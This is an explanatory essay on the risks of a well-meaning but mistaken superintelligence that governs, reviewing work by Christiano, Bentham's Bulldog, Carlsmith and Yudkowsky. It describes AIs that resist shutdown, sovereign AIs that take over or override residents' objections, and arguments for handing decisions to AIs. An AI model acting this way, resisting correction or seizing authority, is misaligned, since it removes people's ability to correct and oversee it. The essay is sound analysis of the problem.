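# Good motives with mistaken judgment in a governing superintelligence

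## What a governing AI is, and what good motives leave open

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A governing superintelligence would also have lasting authority to set policy for a region, a country or the world. Much of the research on the dangers of such a system deals with bad motives, such as those of an AI that pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. But a ruler that wants people to fare well can still ruin them if it makes wrong predictions, has a mistaken idea of what faring well is, or reasons badly from sound ideas.

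To examine that danger on its own, we have to suppose that people already have *motive assurance*, meaning strong evidence that an AI is sincerely trying to do good or to do what people want. Nobody has achieved this for any powerful AI system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, describes AI training as "still far from perfect" and warns that a given model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. A method that ruled out the harmful values would not correct the mistaken views.

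### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs by how they act in the world in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Grace (2014) summarizes the types in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-range aims on its own judgment, without waiting for commands or approval. A governing AI is a sovereign with a very large role, but the term also covers AIs with smaller roles. Grace points out that an AI that worked in an office and made its own decisions there would count.

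The types differ mainly in which safety measures the people around them can use, especially in when those people can see a mistake. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others, so what they could ultimately do would not differ much.

A *task-limited AI* is similar to the genie, but it carries out a bounded job and then stops for review. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists reasons such a system might be easier to make safe. The system can consult its user before and during the job, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. The job takes a limited amount of effort and then ends. The designers also have less to convey. An adequate description of "cure cancer", one that rules out dead patients and other side effects, is difficult to write but may be far simpler than a complete account of everything that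 matters.

Suppose a task-limited AI designs a levee on the wrong side of a farm. It hands over the drawings and stops, so an engineer or the farmer can object before anyone builds it. A sovereign AI with the same mistaken belief builds the levee and moves on to the next measure. People discover the mistake when the farm floods, and by then other policies may depend on the levee's location. In the worst case, the result is *lock-in*, a state that is practically impossible to reverse.

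Review has its own weaknesses. An AI that previews its plans must summarise them heavily. Grace observes that if the AI is wrong about its users' values and does not know how, it has no reason to point out the feature they would hate. Review also takes time. The delay matters little if the AI checks in once a day, but a great deal if someone must understand every decision. A task-limited AI also leaves enormous power with whoever gives the orders, and Arbital counts the temptation this creates as the obvious disadvantage of such an AI.

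In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much safety the waiting adds. Christiano imagined slightly altering a genie that behaves safely with human involvement. Whenever the original would consult a person, the altered version does so only with small probability, and otherwise predicts the person's answer and acts on the prediction. It can then fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or if the original genie would have failed too. Christiano expected most wrong predictions to do little harm, and thought that real human involvement in every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people well enough to dispense with their checks is probably much harder than getting a cautious AI to do a limited job and report the large effects it expects.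 He put the probability that a sovereign is a lot harder to build at more than 50%.

Christiano's case relies on the idea that an AI that mispredicts people will do things they dislike only for a while. That is reasonable when people can object to the AI's next action, but much less reasonable once the AI has lasting authority and no longer consults them.

### Alignment as a statement about motives

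People use the word "aligned" loosely, often for any AI that turns out well. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defines it more narrowly. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if A "is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to serve an employer. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but, on this definition, not more aligned.

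In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "A wants what H wants". On the *de dicto* reading, A wants whatever fits the description "what H wants". On the *de re* reading, A wants the particular thing that H wants, namely oranges, which is false in this example. Christiano's definition uses the *de dicto* reading, so evidence of A's alignment, however strong, gives no information about whether A knows which fruit H prefers.

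Christiano lists mistakes that an aligned AI may still make. It may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H, its human operator, wants at a particular moment. It may know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effect, or it may foresee the side effect and not realise that H would mind. It can make moral and psychological errors. It can also misjudge when to ask H a question, staying silent when it should have spoken because it overestimates how much the question would annoy H. It may also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This last error is a particular problem for a governing AI, because a well-motivated ruler that designs its own successor could hand power to an unaligned one by mistake.

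Christiano kept the definition narrow because a broader one would have included problems that seemed less urgent and that probably call for quite different techniques. He also concedes that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means. The second difficulty is worse for a governing AI, because H is then a whole population rather than one shopper, and its members want incompatible things and will want other things in twenty years.

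### Four requirements, and a river basin

Askell and colleagues trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. For a governing AI, it helps to separate values into motives and content, because the apples example shows that a motive can be good while its content is mistaken. The AI then needs four things. The first is good *motives*. The second is a sound *world model*, meaning correct enough beliefs about how things are and what its actions will cause. The third is the right *value content*, which is its understanding of what "good" or "what people want" consists of. The fourth is sound *moral reasoning*, the ability to work out what to do from values and facts, including when values conflict or a case is new.

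The hardest part of moral reasoning is probably *value extrapolation*, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. One well-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would make this the AI's whole aim. Extrapolating values requires *philosophical competence*, the ability to make progress on questions that have no agreed test for a right answer.

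An invented case shows how the requirements can fail separately. An AI governs a river basin with two million residents. It runs the dams, decides who may build where and spends the tax revenue. Inspectors have verified that it wants the residents to do well.

Suppose this AI has a faulty world model. It keeps the main reservoir nearly full each spring so that farmers will have water in August. It estimates the yearly chance of a flood too large for the spillway at one in a thousand, but the true chance is one in fifty. The estimate is too low because most of the river records date from before the forests upstream were cleared. Over twenty years, the AI expects a 2% chance of disaster, while the residents face a chance of about 33%. The flood comes in the ninth year and submerges the lower towns. The AI had good values and reasoned correctly from its forecast. If the chance had been one in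 a thousand, keeping the reservoir nearly full might well have been the kinder policy.

The AI could instead forecast correctly but have the wrong value content. Suppose it equates faring well with the satisfaction that residents report in a yearly survey, and it builds a weir that ends the river fishery. The fishing families, who used to rate their lives at 7.8 out of 10, fall to 6 but are back at 7.7 within three years, since people get used to a lot. The AI records a loss of a tenth of a point and builds weirs on the other tributaries. It would say, truthfully, that it wants these families to fare well, but it is in fact pursuing their survey score.

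An AI can also reason badly from accurate forecasts and good values. Suppose it understands that a good life includes a home, neighbours and ties to a place. A new reservoir would flood a village of 400 people and make heating slightly cheaper for the other two million residents. The AI scores the loss at 4 units per villager, or 1,600 in all, and the cheaper heating at a thousandth of a unit per resident, or 2,000 in all, so it floods the valley. The multiplication is correct, but the AI has gone from believing that all these things matter to believing that their sum should decide, and nothing in its values supports that step. Philosophers disagree about when many small benefits can outweigh a grave loss to a few, but this example assumes only that they do not here.

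The inspectors would find the same motives in every case, but the other evidence would differ. River gauge readings may eventually contradict the flood forecast, and a well-meaning AI would presumably revise it, though a rare flood can come before there is enough data to show the error. The survey cannot expose the mistake about satisfaction, because the AI uses the survey as its own standard of success. In the case of the drowned village, the AI correctly predicted the loss, included it in its accounts and judged it worth bearing, so only someone who disputes its argument will see the mistake. If the AI had been task-limited, the villagers could have disputed that argument before the valley was flooded.

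The boundaries are less clear in practice. An AI might adopt its satisfaction standard because of a bad argument, so that faulty reasoning produces the faulty content. Value extrapolation blurs the boundaries further. The AI might ask what the villagers would think of the move after ten years in a new town and with full knowledge of the alternatives. It could forecast their answer, but it could not tell from the forecast whether those later selves would be better judges or merely people who had got used to the town.

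### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People might install a governing AI by a formal act, or they might drift into the arrangement gradually. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo (2026) proposes two terms for tracking this. *Trust handoff* puts AIs in a position where they could take over if they chose to, and *decision handoff* lets AIs make the important decisions, formally or in practice. For example, a programmer hands over some trust by letting an AI write most of a codebase when they would not notice if it planted security holes, and hands over decisions by accepting nearly every design choice it suggests.

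Decision handoff can happen even if the AI cannot overrule anyone. Kokotajlo compares it to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. An AI could be *corrigible*, willing to let the people responsible for it stop, change or overrule it, and still govern in practice. In one branch of *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems formally answer to a human committee and negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart. The committee does not object, because whenever it objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the committee was wrong.

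The draft's most useful comparison for the question of motives is a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board or scheme against its members, and would always obey its orders. The board may still be right not to hire them, because the candidate may have different values, a different philosophy or a greater appetite for risk, and could take the organisation somewhere the board never meant it to go. The analogy does not fit the supposed AI exactly, since some of these candidates want something else, whereas motive assurance covers wanting to do good as well as honesty. But a candidate who shares the board's wish to help the poor and has a bad theory of what helps them presents the same difficulty.

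Greenblatt and Stastny (2026), in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, use "full deference" for the case in which people no longer have control and trust the AI for everything. In a reply to Kokotajlo, one of the two gave three conditions for a full decision handoff to be likely to go well: the AIs must seek little or no power for their own ends; they must really be trying to do the desired thing, even on tasks that are extremely hard to check; and they must be wise and competent at those tasks, such as deciding an AI company's safety strategy. Motive assurance would go a long way towards meeting the first two conditions, but it would not make the AIs competent. According to the reply, a lack of competence may be a larger obstacle in practice than power-seeking.

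Another commenter found the terms imprecise. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, and its board spends little time watching them, yet few people would say that the shareholders have "handed off trust". The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well the checks are designed, and whether one AI or many competing ones hold power. Kokotajlo granted that the analogy had force, and the draft treats handing off trust and handing off decisions as matters of degree. The distinction is still useful, because evidence about motives bears much more directly on trust than on decisions.

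A handoff also doesn't have to wait until the AIs are good at everything. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, imagines AIs that take charge before they have surpassed people in philosophy or large-scale forecasting, and that spend the following months phoning human experts for advice. The AIs might hand power back, for instance if they concluded that the handoff had been a mistake, so Nardo would keep human decision-making institutions in place. A reader replied that keeping them is unlikely to be enough, because people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own, and their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost it.

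## The case for letting a well-meaning superintelligence govern

Human review is slow and may lose its value over time, so some people conclude that a good enough AI should make decisions without it. Some of them think good motives are nearly enough, because a well-meaning AI will take care of the rest. Others would hand over power only to an AI that has also shown good judgment.

### An AI that corrects itself

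The first version relies on an argument about error:

1. An AI that sincerely wants people to fare well also wants to find its own mistakes, since they leave people worse off.
2. A superintelligent AI is better than anyone else at finding them.
3. So the longer it governs, the fewer and smaller its mistakes become.

This fits some mistakes well, such as the reservoir AI's flood estimate, which more data could correct. But the argument supports letting the AI govern only if the AI can recognise every serious kind of mistake and none of its early mistakes does irreparable harm.

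Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, gives a reason to expect errors to shrink. Most agents will build successors that share their own preferences. If the first agent has a distorted idea of what people want, its successors inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the preferences of its overseer, the person responsible for it. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the rough version improved. Christiano therefore describes a broad "basin of attraction", a range of slightly wrong starting points that lead to the same acceptable outcome. He compares the successive AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a stumble there does little harm.

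The AI would not need to know much about people at the start. Without a detailed model of human preferences, it could still predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to turn off, or that people dislike being lied to. A smarter AI should predict such things better.

However, the argument depends on the overseer. Christiano contrasts the corrigible agent with one that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only to serve those values. If the second agent's values differed slightly from the overseer's, the two would become adversaries. A sovereign that acts on its own understanding of the good is much closer to this second agent. It still wants to fix its errors, but it decides what counts as an error using values that may be wrong.

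Greenblatt and Stastny extend the idea from corrigibility to wisdom and competence. In their "Basin of Good Deference", the first AIs that people defer to are aligned, wise and capable enough to make the next ones more so. Greenblatt and Stastny put the AIs' chance of managing the risks at possibly more than 90%, if the AIs have a good start and a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers. They are less sure how hard it is to get that good start. They would defer first to AIs roughly as capable as top human experts, not to a superintelligence, and would let people decide long-run questions such as how to govern Earth.

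### Motivation and competence

Similar optimism appears in the online discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed dividing the problem of building a good AI into *motivation*, which means getting the AI to try to do what people want, and *competence*, which means making it able to succeed.

Shah was comparing this with an approach in which designers define the behaviour they want and then build a system to optimise for it. Under that approach, even a slight flaw in the definition can be ruinous, because a powerful optimiser pursues whatever the definition literally rewards. Shah expected a well-motivated AI to do less harm when it failed, since incompetence would probably cause small problems. Human beings also make the goal of building such an AI seem achievable, because we can easily imagine a person who really tries to help someone,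 but hardly one who could write down the best possible behaviour for achieving the other person's goals.

Shah also offered something close to the missing premise about irreparable harm. Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do.

Neither Christiano nor Shah argued for a sovereign AI. Christiano's definition describes a research problem that people could solve without giving an AI any authority. The AI that Shah described stays deferential, and its role grows slowly enough for people to work out what they want. Shah was pessimistic about what it would do without their lead. He doubted that it would help its operators work out how to make progress in philosophy if they didn't see the need themselves. Anyone who uses the division to argue for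 government by AI has to explain why a sovereign would do better.

One participant liked the division but objected to treating competence as less urgent. Competence includes helping people understand their own values and avoiding damage to those values. A well-meaning AI could damage them by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, or by offering pleasures they cannot resist. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive while sincerely trying to help. The participant thought this danger comparable to the danger from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within a couple of decades. The participant counted about twenty researchers then working mostly on motivation and none on this problem.

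Christiano agreed that a definition should not be a hidden way of setting priorities. He still thought motivation was more important, and guessed that work on how values change would do about a tenth as much good. But he was happy for one person to work on it for every ten working on motivation, which would have meant two researchers instead of none.

The critic also questioned Shah's point about irreversible actions. An action is reversible if people can undo the effects that matter, so an AI needs some idea of what matters before it can tell which actions are safe. For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, any resources not used to stop the colonisation of space might be an irreparable loss. Shah answered that the AI could stay close to the status quo and ask before doing anything that people would find crazy, much as employees know which decisions need their manager's approval.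 That rule is sensible for an employee, but a sovereign has no manager to ask, and governing for the long term often means departing from the status quo.

Another critic doubted that well-intentioned mistakes would stay small. If a machine infers what people want from how they act, but has a false theory of human behaviour, it could get their preferences entirely wrong. It is then hard to say whether the machine is mistaken about people's wishes or has a different goal. A defender of Christiano's definition granted that a well-intentioned AI could in theory adopt a sophisticated plan that was catastrophic for its user, but thought this would be surprising, especially in a system trained to be corrigible. The critic took this as an admission that good intentions are not enough and that corrigibility is a separate requirement. If so, the defender's optimism does not apply to an AI that governs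 without waiting for anyone's approval.

### Ethics from the search for coherent goals

The philosopher Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a superintelligence might become ethical even if its makers gave it a trivial goal.

Petersen's example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Programmers cannot settle in advance everything that counts as a paperclip, such as whether to include staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips. The AI therefore has to learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for judging a final goal looks like a further goal, which would then be the real final goal. Petersen suggests that coherence can serve as the standard without being a goal itself. The AI would adjust its goals and beliefs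 until they fit together, treating none as beyond revision.

The next step extends coherence over time, since an AI that makes plans must expect its future selves to carry them out. Petersen borrows the example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she needs to hire thugs to drag her there. Hortense seems less like one person with an odd preference than like two people with conflicting aims.

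Software can copy and rewrite itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between a past self and the people who designed it. An AI built to make paperclips should therefore ask why its designers wanted them, and would presumably learn that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals grew out of other people's goals, so the AI ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this search is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

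He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way. The argument may not apply to goals simple enough to specify completely in advance, and he too advises treading "very carefully". Verified good motives would presumably improve the odds, because the AI would already care about other people. But good motives would not settle how to reconcile people's conflicting wishes. There may be many coherent ways to do that, and even the AI that drowned a village to make heating slightly cheaper had a coherent view.

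### Handing power to morally reflective AIs

The second version of the case requires much more before anyone gives up power. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that we should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and sometimes change their values as a result. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

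The essay gives three reasons for handing control to AIs: virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, but designers can aim directly at compassion and honour, so AIs could become far more virtuous than any person. They could also become far more intelligent, which will matter for problems such as sharing out the resources of space without wasting them in competition. And technology may change so quickly that people can't make some decisions fast enough.

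Kokotajlo describes more immediate situations where speed and trust could matter. If an arms race were close to becoming a world war, putting AIs in charge of diplomacy and military strategy might be the best remaining option. The United States and China might also want a lasting treaty, and trust suitably designed AIs, but not each other's leaders, to keep it. Nardo suggests that other parties might trust AIs more because they could inspect an AI's code. Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to put AIs in a position to take over too early, and then to insist on human approval long after it has stopped helping.

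Speed is an advantage only if the decisions are good, because an AI that acts faster than people can follow also makes mistakes before they can object.

The argument for choosing *reflective* AIs depends on a ranking of three kinds of future. In an optimal world, decision-makers use resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral views. An AI might find this compromise by working out which views people would hold after reflection and giving each view votes in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its support. In an unguided world, nobody optimises for any particular set of values, much as today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise one. The author expects a successful handoff to produce the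 optimal world if objective moral truths exist and the compromise world if they don't. Without a handoff, the author expects the unguided world.

The value falls so steeply because small differences in ethics can have enormous effects on a civilisation spread across space. On one view in population ethics, the best future is the one with the greatest total welfare. On another, an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. A future that is ideal on the first view may contain vast numbers of lives below the threshold, which would make it actively bad on the second.

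Taken at face value, these guesses would justify large gambles. If the optimal world is worth 1, the unguided world is worth at most 0.01. A handoff with only a 2% chance of reaching the optimal world would then be worth 0.02, at least twice as much as not handing off, even if every failure left a future of no value. But failures can be worse than that. If a failed handoff were as bad as the optimal world is good, the chance of success would have to be slightly above 50% to justify the gamble. The large gap in value between the optimal world and the others also makes the AI's task harder, since an AI whose ethics were almost right could still lose most of the value.

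### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend gambling at such odds. The essay sets six conditions that AIs should meet before they make most critical decisions.

| Condition | What it requires | Test given in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no underlying scheming motives | Friendly behaviour in important situations where it could misbehave, or examination of its internal workings |
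| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and skill in finding it | A survey of professional philosophers, and philosophy benchmarks |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence | None |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | None |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision it makes, and immense superiority to people before it makes most of them | None |
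| Testing | A record of good decisions | Low-stakes work such as running a company, then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI |

Only the alignment condition requires that the AI not scheme. The other five go beyond that, so even this advocate of handoff does not think it is enough to be assured of the AI's motives. An interest in moral truth and a willingness to reconsider are also partly matters of motive, but an AI could have both and still be a poor philosopher.

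Of the three conditions without a test, intelligence is probably the easiest to measure, although the essay does not define how much superiority counts as immense. The no lock-in and coherence conditions are harder to check because together they require that the AI's values be able to change, but only for good reasons. Anyone who sees the values change has to judge whether the reason was good. That judgment takes philosophical skill, and a human judge may have less of it than the AI.

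Another weakness of the company test is that it may not reveal an AI's mistaken idea of a good life. Accounts and sales show fairly soon whether managers have done well, by a standard that most people involved accept. The AI that treated survey scores as the whole of welfare might have run a company very well without anyone discovering its mistake.

In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He concedes that reflection may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, which would leave an AI with the wrong starting points still wrong. If so, the coherence that Petersen relies on would not be enough. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein also discussed why smart AIs will not necessarily converge on good values.

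### Answers to five worries

After replying to the charge that handoff would disenfranchise people, Bentham's Bulldog considers five worries about how it might go wrong, starting with misalignment. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that nobody should hand over control until people are sure they have solved alignment, unless the alternative is worse, but denies that this is an objection in principle, because in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved it or be dead. That may be true of an AI that wants to destroy them. But a well-meaning AI with a mistaken idea of the good could leave everyone alive for those 500 years, and their survival would not reveal the mistake.

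The second worry is that a company or government could seize power through an AI that served its interests. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the governing AIs, or a rule that leading models from several companies must agree on a plan before it goes ahead. Human and AI investigators would check for collusion. Requiring agreement could also catch honest mistakes, but not those the models share, and models trained on similar data may well share some.

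Third, a handoff might lock in the AI's values. The author replies that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that leaving power with humans, who may later pass it to AIs, is not obviously safer than giving it to AIs that may later pass it back. Even so, an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, and developers should train AIs to worry about lock-in. Such a process would protect people only if the AI respected it even when convinced that they were wrong to take power back.

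The fourth worry is that no AI will be good enough at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the odds are decent that one eventually will be, and expects even an upgraded version of Claude to make better high-stakes decisions than people do. In the follow-up, Bentham's Bulldog imagines such an AI being somewhat better than the best human philosophers, but thinks it would probably still miss most of the future's possible value. This AI could pass the proposed survey, which asks philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, so the survey's standard is much lower than what the optimal world requires.

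The last worry is that it would be better to keep people in charge and have AIs advise them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as a temporary stage, but argues that once AIs make better decisions than people, a human veto would be like letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. With AI advisers, past societies would probably have avoided some of their worst wrongs but still committed others. People often fail to act on moral conclusions they already accept, so they would probably ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals far more seriously. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people have already made the moral changes they found easiest to accept, so the remaining errors are likely to be the ones they most resist correcting.

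The chess comparison assumes that results will show whose judgment is better. A novice who cannot follow Carlsen's moves can still see that he wins, but when an AI and the residents of a valley disagree about whether to flood a village, no later result will show who was right. People's resistance is poor evidence of whether the AI is right or wrong, because the proposals they resist most could include both the moral truths they least want to hear and the AI's worst mistakes.

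## The case for keeping the power to correct it

When an AI and the residents of a valley disagree, and no later result can show who was right, the outcome depends on who has the final say. One argument for leaving the final say with people is that an AI's values do not need to be as accurate if people can stop it. A separate argument, based on legitimacy, would apply even if the AI never made a mistake.

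### Exact values or the ability to stop

In 2022 Yudkowsky described two approaches to building a superintelligence that does not destroy its makers. The first is to build a sovereign that "wants exactly what we extrapolated-want", with values correctly extrapolated from ours. People could let it reshape whole galaxies "without it accepting any human input trying to stop it", because they would have no reason to stop it. The second is to build a corrigible AI, whose values do not quite match people's but which "somehow fails to kill us" or take over.

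A sovereign in Bostrom's sense may have poor judgment. Yudkowsky uses the word for a special case, a superintelligence whose values are so accurate that human correction could only make things worse.

Confirming that an AI has good motives does not establish that it meets either description. The inspectors in the river basin did not learn whether the AI's idea of doing well was exactly right, or whether it would stop building weirs if the residents told it to.

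Yudkowsky thought both approaches were beyond existing methods. He argued that human values are too complicated to teach an AI correctly on the first try, and that a sovereign accepting no human input could not be corrected afterwards. He doubted that an AI could be made corrigible because almost any goal would give it a reason to stay in operation.

### Why obedience may tolerate more error

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a co-author of Claude's constitution, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same contrast in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He grants that if an AI's long-range aims are slightly wrong and it pursues them hard enough, the result may contain almost nothing that people value, and that current training methods are not precise enough to avoid this. But he argues that developers should aim to build AI that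 follows instructions safely, rather than a sovereign. Among other things, such an AI never resists being shut down or having its values changed, and never takes over.

The argument depends on the difference between aiming at outcomes and applying a standard to actions. An AI that aims at an outcome searches for the future that scores highest by its values, and a small flaw in those values can change which future it chooses. An AI that applies a standard asks whether each action is acceptable. If its standard forbids lying, it will not lie now even to prevent itself from telling five lies later. Carlsmith wants AIs to follow instructions in the same way. Such an AI shuts down when told to, even though it will follow no more instructions once it is off. An AI trying to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to refuse.

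Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with making the most catlike image possible. A system with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still label most of the photographs correctly. But the image that best fits its concept may look much less like a cat, because the system is now searching for an extreme case. Carlsmith thinks rejecting forbidden actions is more like labelling photographs.

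He makes the same point with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", an invented value that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI might still refuse every lie that would help it gain power, just as two honest people can disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in real ones. Even if its standard fails, the result need not be a grab for power, because power helps with almost any long-range aim but usually doesn't make a single action more honest or schmonest.

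Suppose the basin AI, which treats survey scores as the whole of welfare, builds its first weir and the residents order it to stop. It can obey without understanding why the fishery mattered to the fishing families, as long as it recognises the order and treats it as binding. The basin then loses one fishery instead of all of them. This protection works only if the residents notice what they have lost and object in time.

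Carlsmith presents all this as his best guess. He notes that people have argued for the fragility of value, but he has seen no similar argument for a "fragility of corrigibility", the claim that slightly wrong standards for actions would probably lead to a catastrophic seizure of power. The lack of such an argument does not show that corrigibility is robust. His positive evidence is that current models, despite their lapses, follow instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training, though none of them has had anything like a government's power.

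### A perfectly benevolent ruler as the end point

Carlsmith gives several reasons not to treat a perfectly benevolent ruler as the clear goal, with corrigible AI only a stopgap until people can build one. Someone could hold that view and still accept all of the argument so far.

The first reason to keep the power to correct a superintelligent ruler is that its task would be difficult. It would have to act well on people's behalf for all time, however much it changed itself. Carlsmith finds it unclear what standard of trust an AI would have to meet for that.

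Carlsmith also argues that even a sovereign with exactly the right long-range values would take over the world if it easily could, because it probably wouldn't expect equally good results from leaving control with "faulty, imperfectly-reflective humans" busy with their own conflicts. The future might be excellent, but people would have lost control of it, and he wants to avoid that whatever the AI's values are.

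A defender could reply that a perfectly benevolent ruler is ideal by definition, since it would take account of any objection to its rule. If people were better off governing themselves, for example, it would let them. Carlsmith answers only that there is "a powerful contrary intuition" against installing any AI dictator, however perfect its motives. Political philosophers can supply an argument to support that intuition.

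Others defend the sovereign as unavoidable. They argue that if attack is much easier than defence, a world with neither a benevolent sovereign nor enforced limits on AI development will eventually fall to someone who builds a sovereign to serve their own values. Carlsmith thinks nobody has adequately defended the premise that attack is much easier. Even if it is true, people could ask corrigible superintelligences how to deal with the problem. The answer might be a minimal set of enforced limits, which he says would carry serious risks of their own.

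Carlsmith prefers a future in which people have safe superintelligent help as AI becomes still more capable, including help in deciding what sorts of sovereign to create, if any. This order of events has an advantage even if his other arguments fail, because people can give up the power to correct AI later but may be unable to get it back from a sovereign.

### Whether anyone can build a corrigible AI

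Carlsmith is answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. As Carlsmith understands them, they agree that corrigible AI is a better near-term target than a sovereign, but they expect the attempt to fail.

An AI with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so the better it reasons about achieving goals, the more reasons it finds to avoid being switched off. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He and his colleagues looked for a consistent mathematical description of an AI that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to bring it about, and he reports that they failed to find one. He compares training an AI to be corrigible with teaching a system that has learned arithmetic that, as a special case, 222 + 222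 = 555. The system may give that answer during training but is very likely to stop when the problems become unfamiliar.

Even an AI with verified good motives has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't help people once it is off. Whether it would let them switch it off anyway depends partly on how sure it is that it knows better than they do.

Carlsmith thinks some of this work has been too narrow, because researchers have looked for an agent that maximises one fixed goal over time and also accepts shutdown. He expects corrigibility to be a standard for the AI's actions instead, which would not fit that model of an agent. But he accepts that there is a real tension, because people will want AIs to carry out long projects, such as making money for them over ten years, and each restriction makes those projects harder. An AI that is forbidden to lie could look for a way to gain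 power without lying. An AI that gives a restriction too little weight will override it to pursue the project, while one that gives it too much may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that advanced minds tend to resist serving someone else's will forever, and he notes that making them serve raises ethical questions.

He answers in part that an AI only has to be corrigible on the tasks people give it, and that people can also limit its opportunities to misbehave. He is most optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. His argument is therefore considerably stronger for a task-limited AI than for a corrigible superintelligence that runs a country, because governing would give the superintelligence opportunities to misuse power every day.

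### Knowing best and having the right to rule

Even if the AI made none of these errors and always chose the best policy, it would not follow that it had a right to choose. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) probably gives the clearest statement of the reason. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require things of people by commanding them. He considers commands legitimate when the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which they are. But he argues that it does not follow that those people should rule, and he calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy".

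A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. So the fact that nobody would put a diagnosis to a vote doesn't show that experts should rule. Estlund also argues that if knowledge gave people authority, whoever held the true religious view would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely and reasonably doubted it. He concludes that a ruler's justification has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A view can be mistaken and still qualify, but the views of people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others, do not.

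The quality of decisions still matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would do as well as an election. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, but it only has to be the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view, not the most accurate of all.

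The economist Bryan Caplan was not persuaded by Estlund. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of their exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he writes that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that the test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

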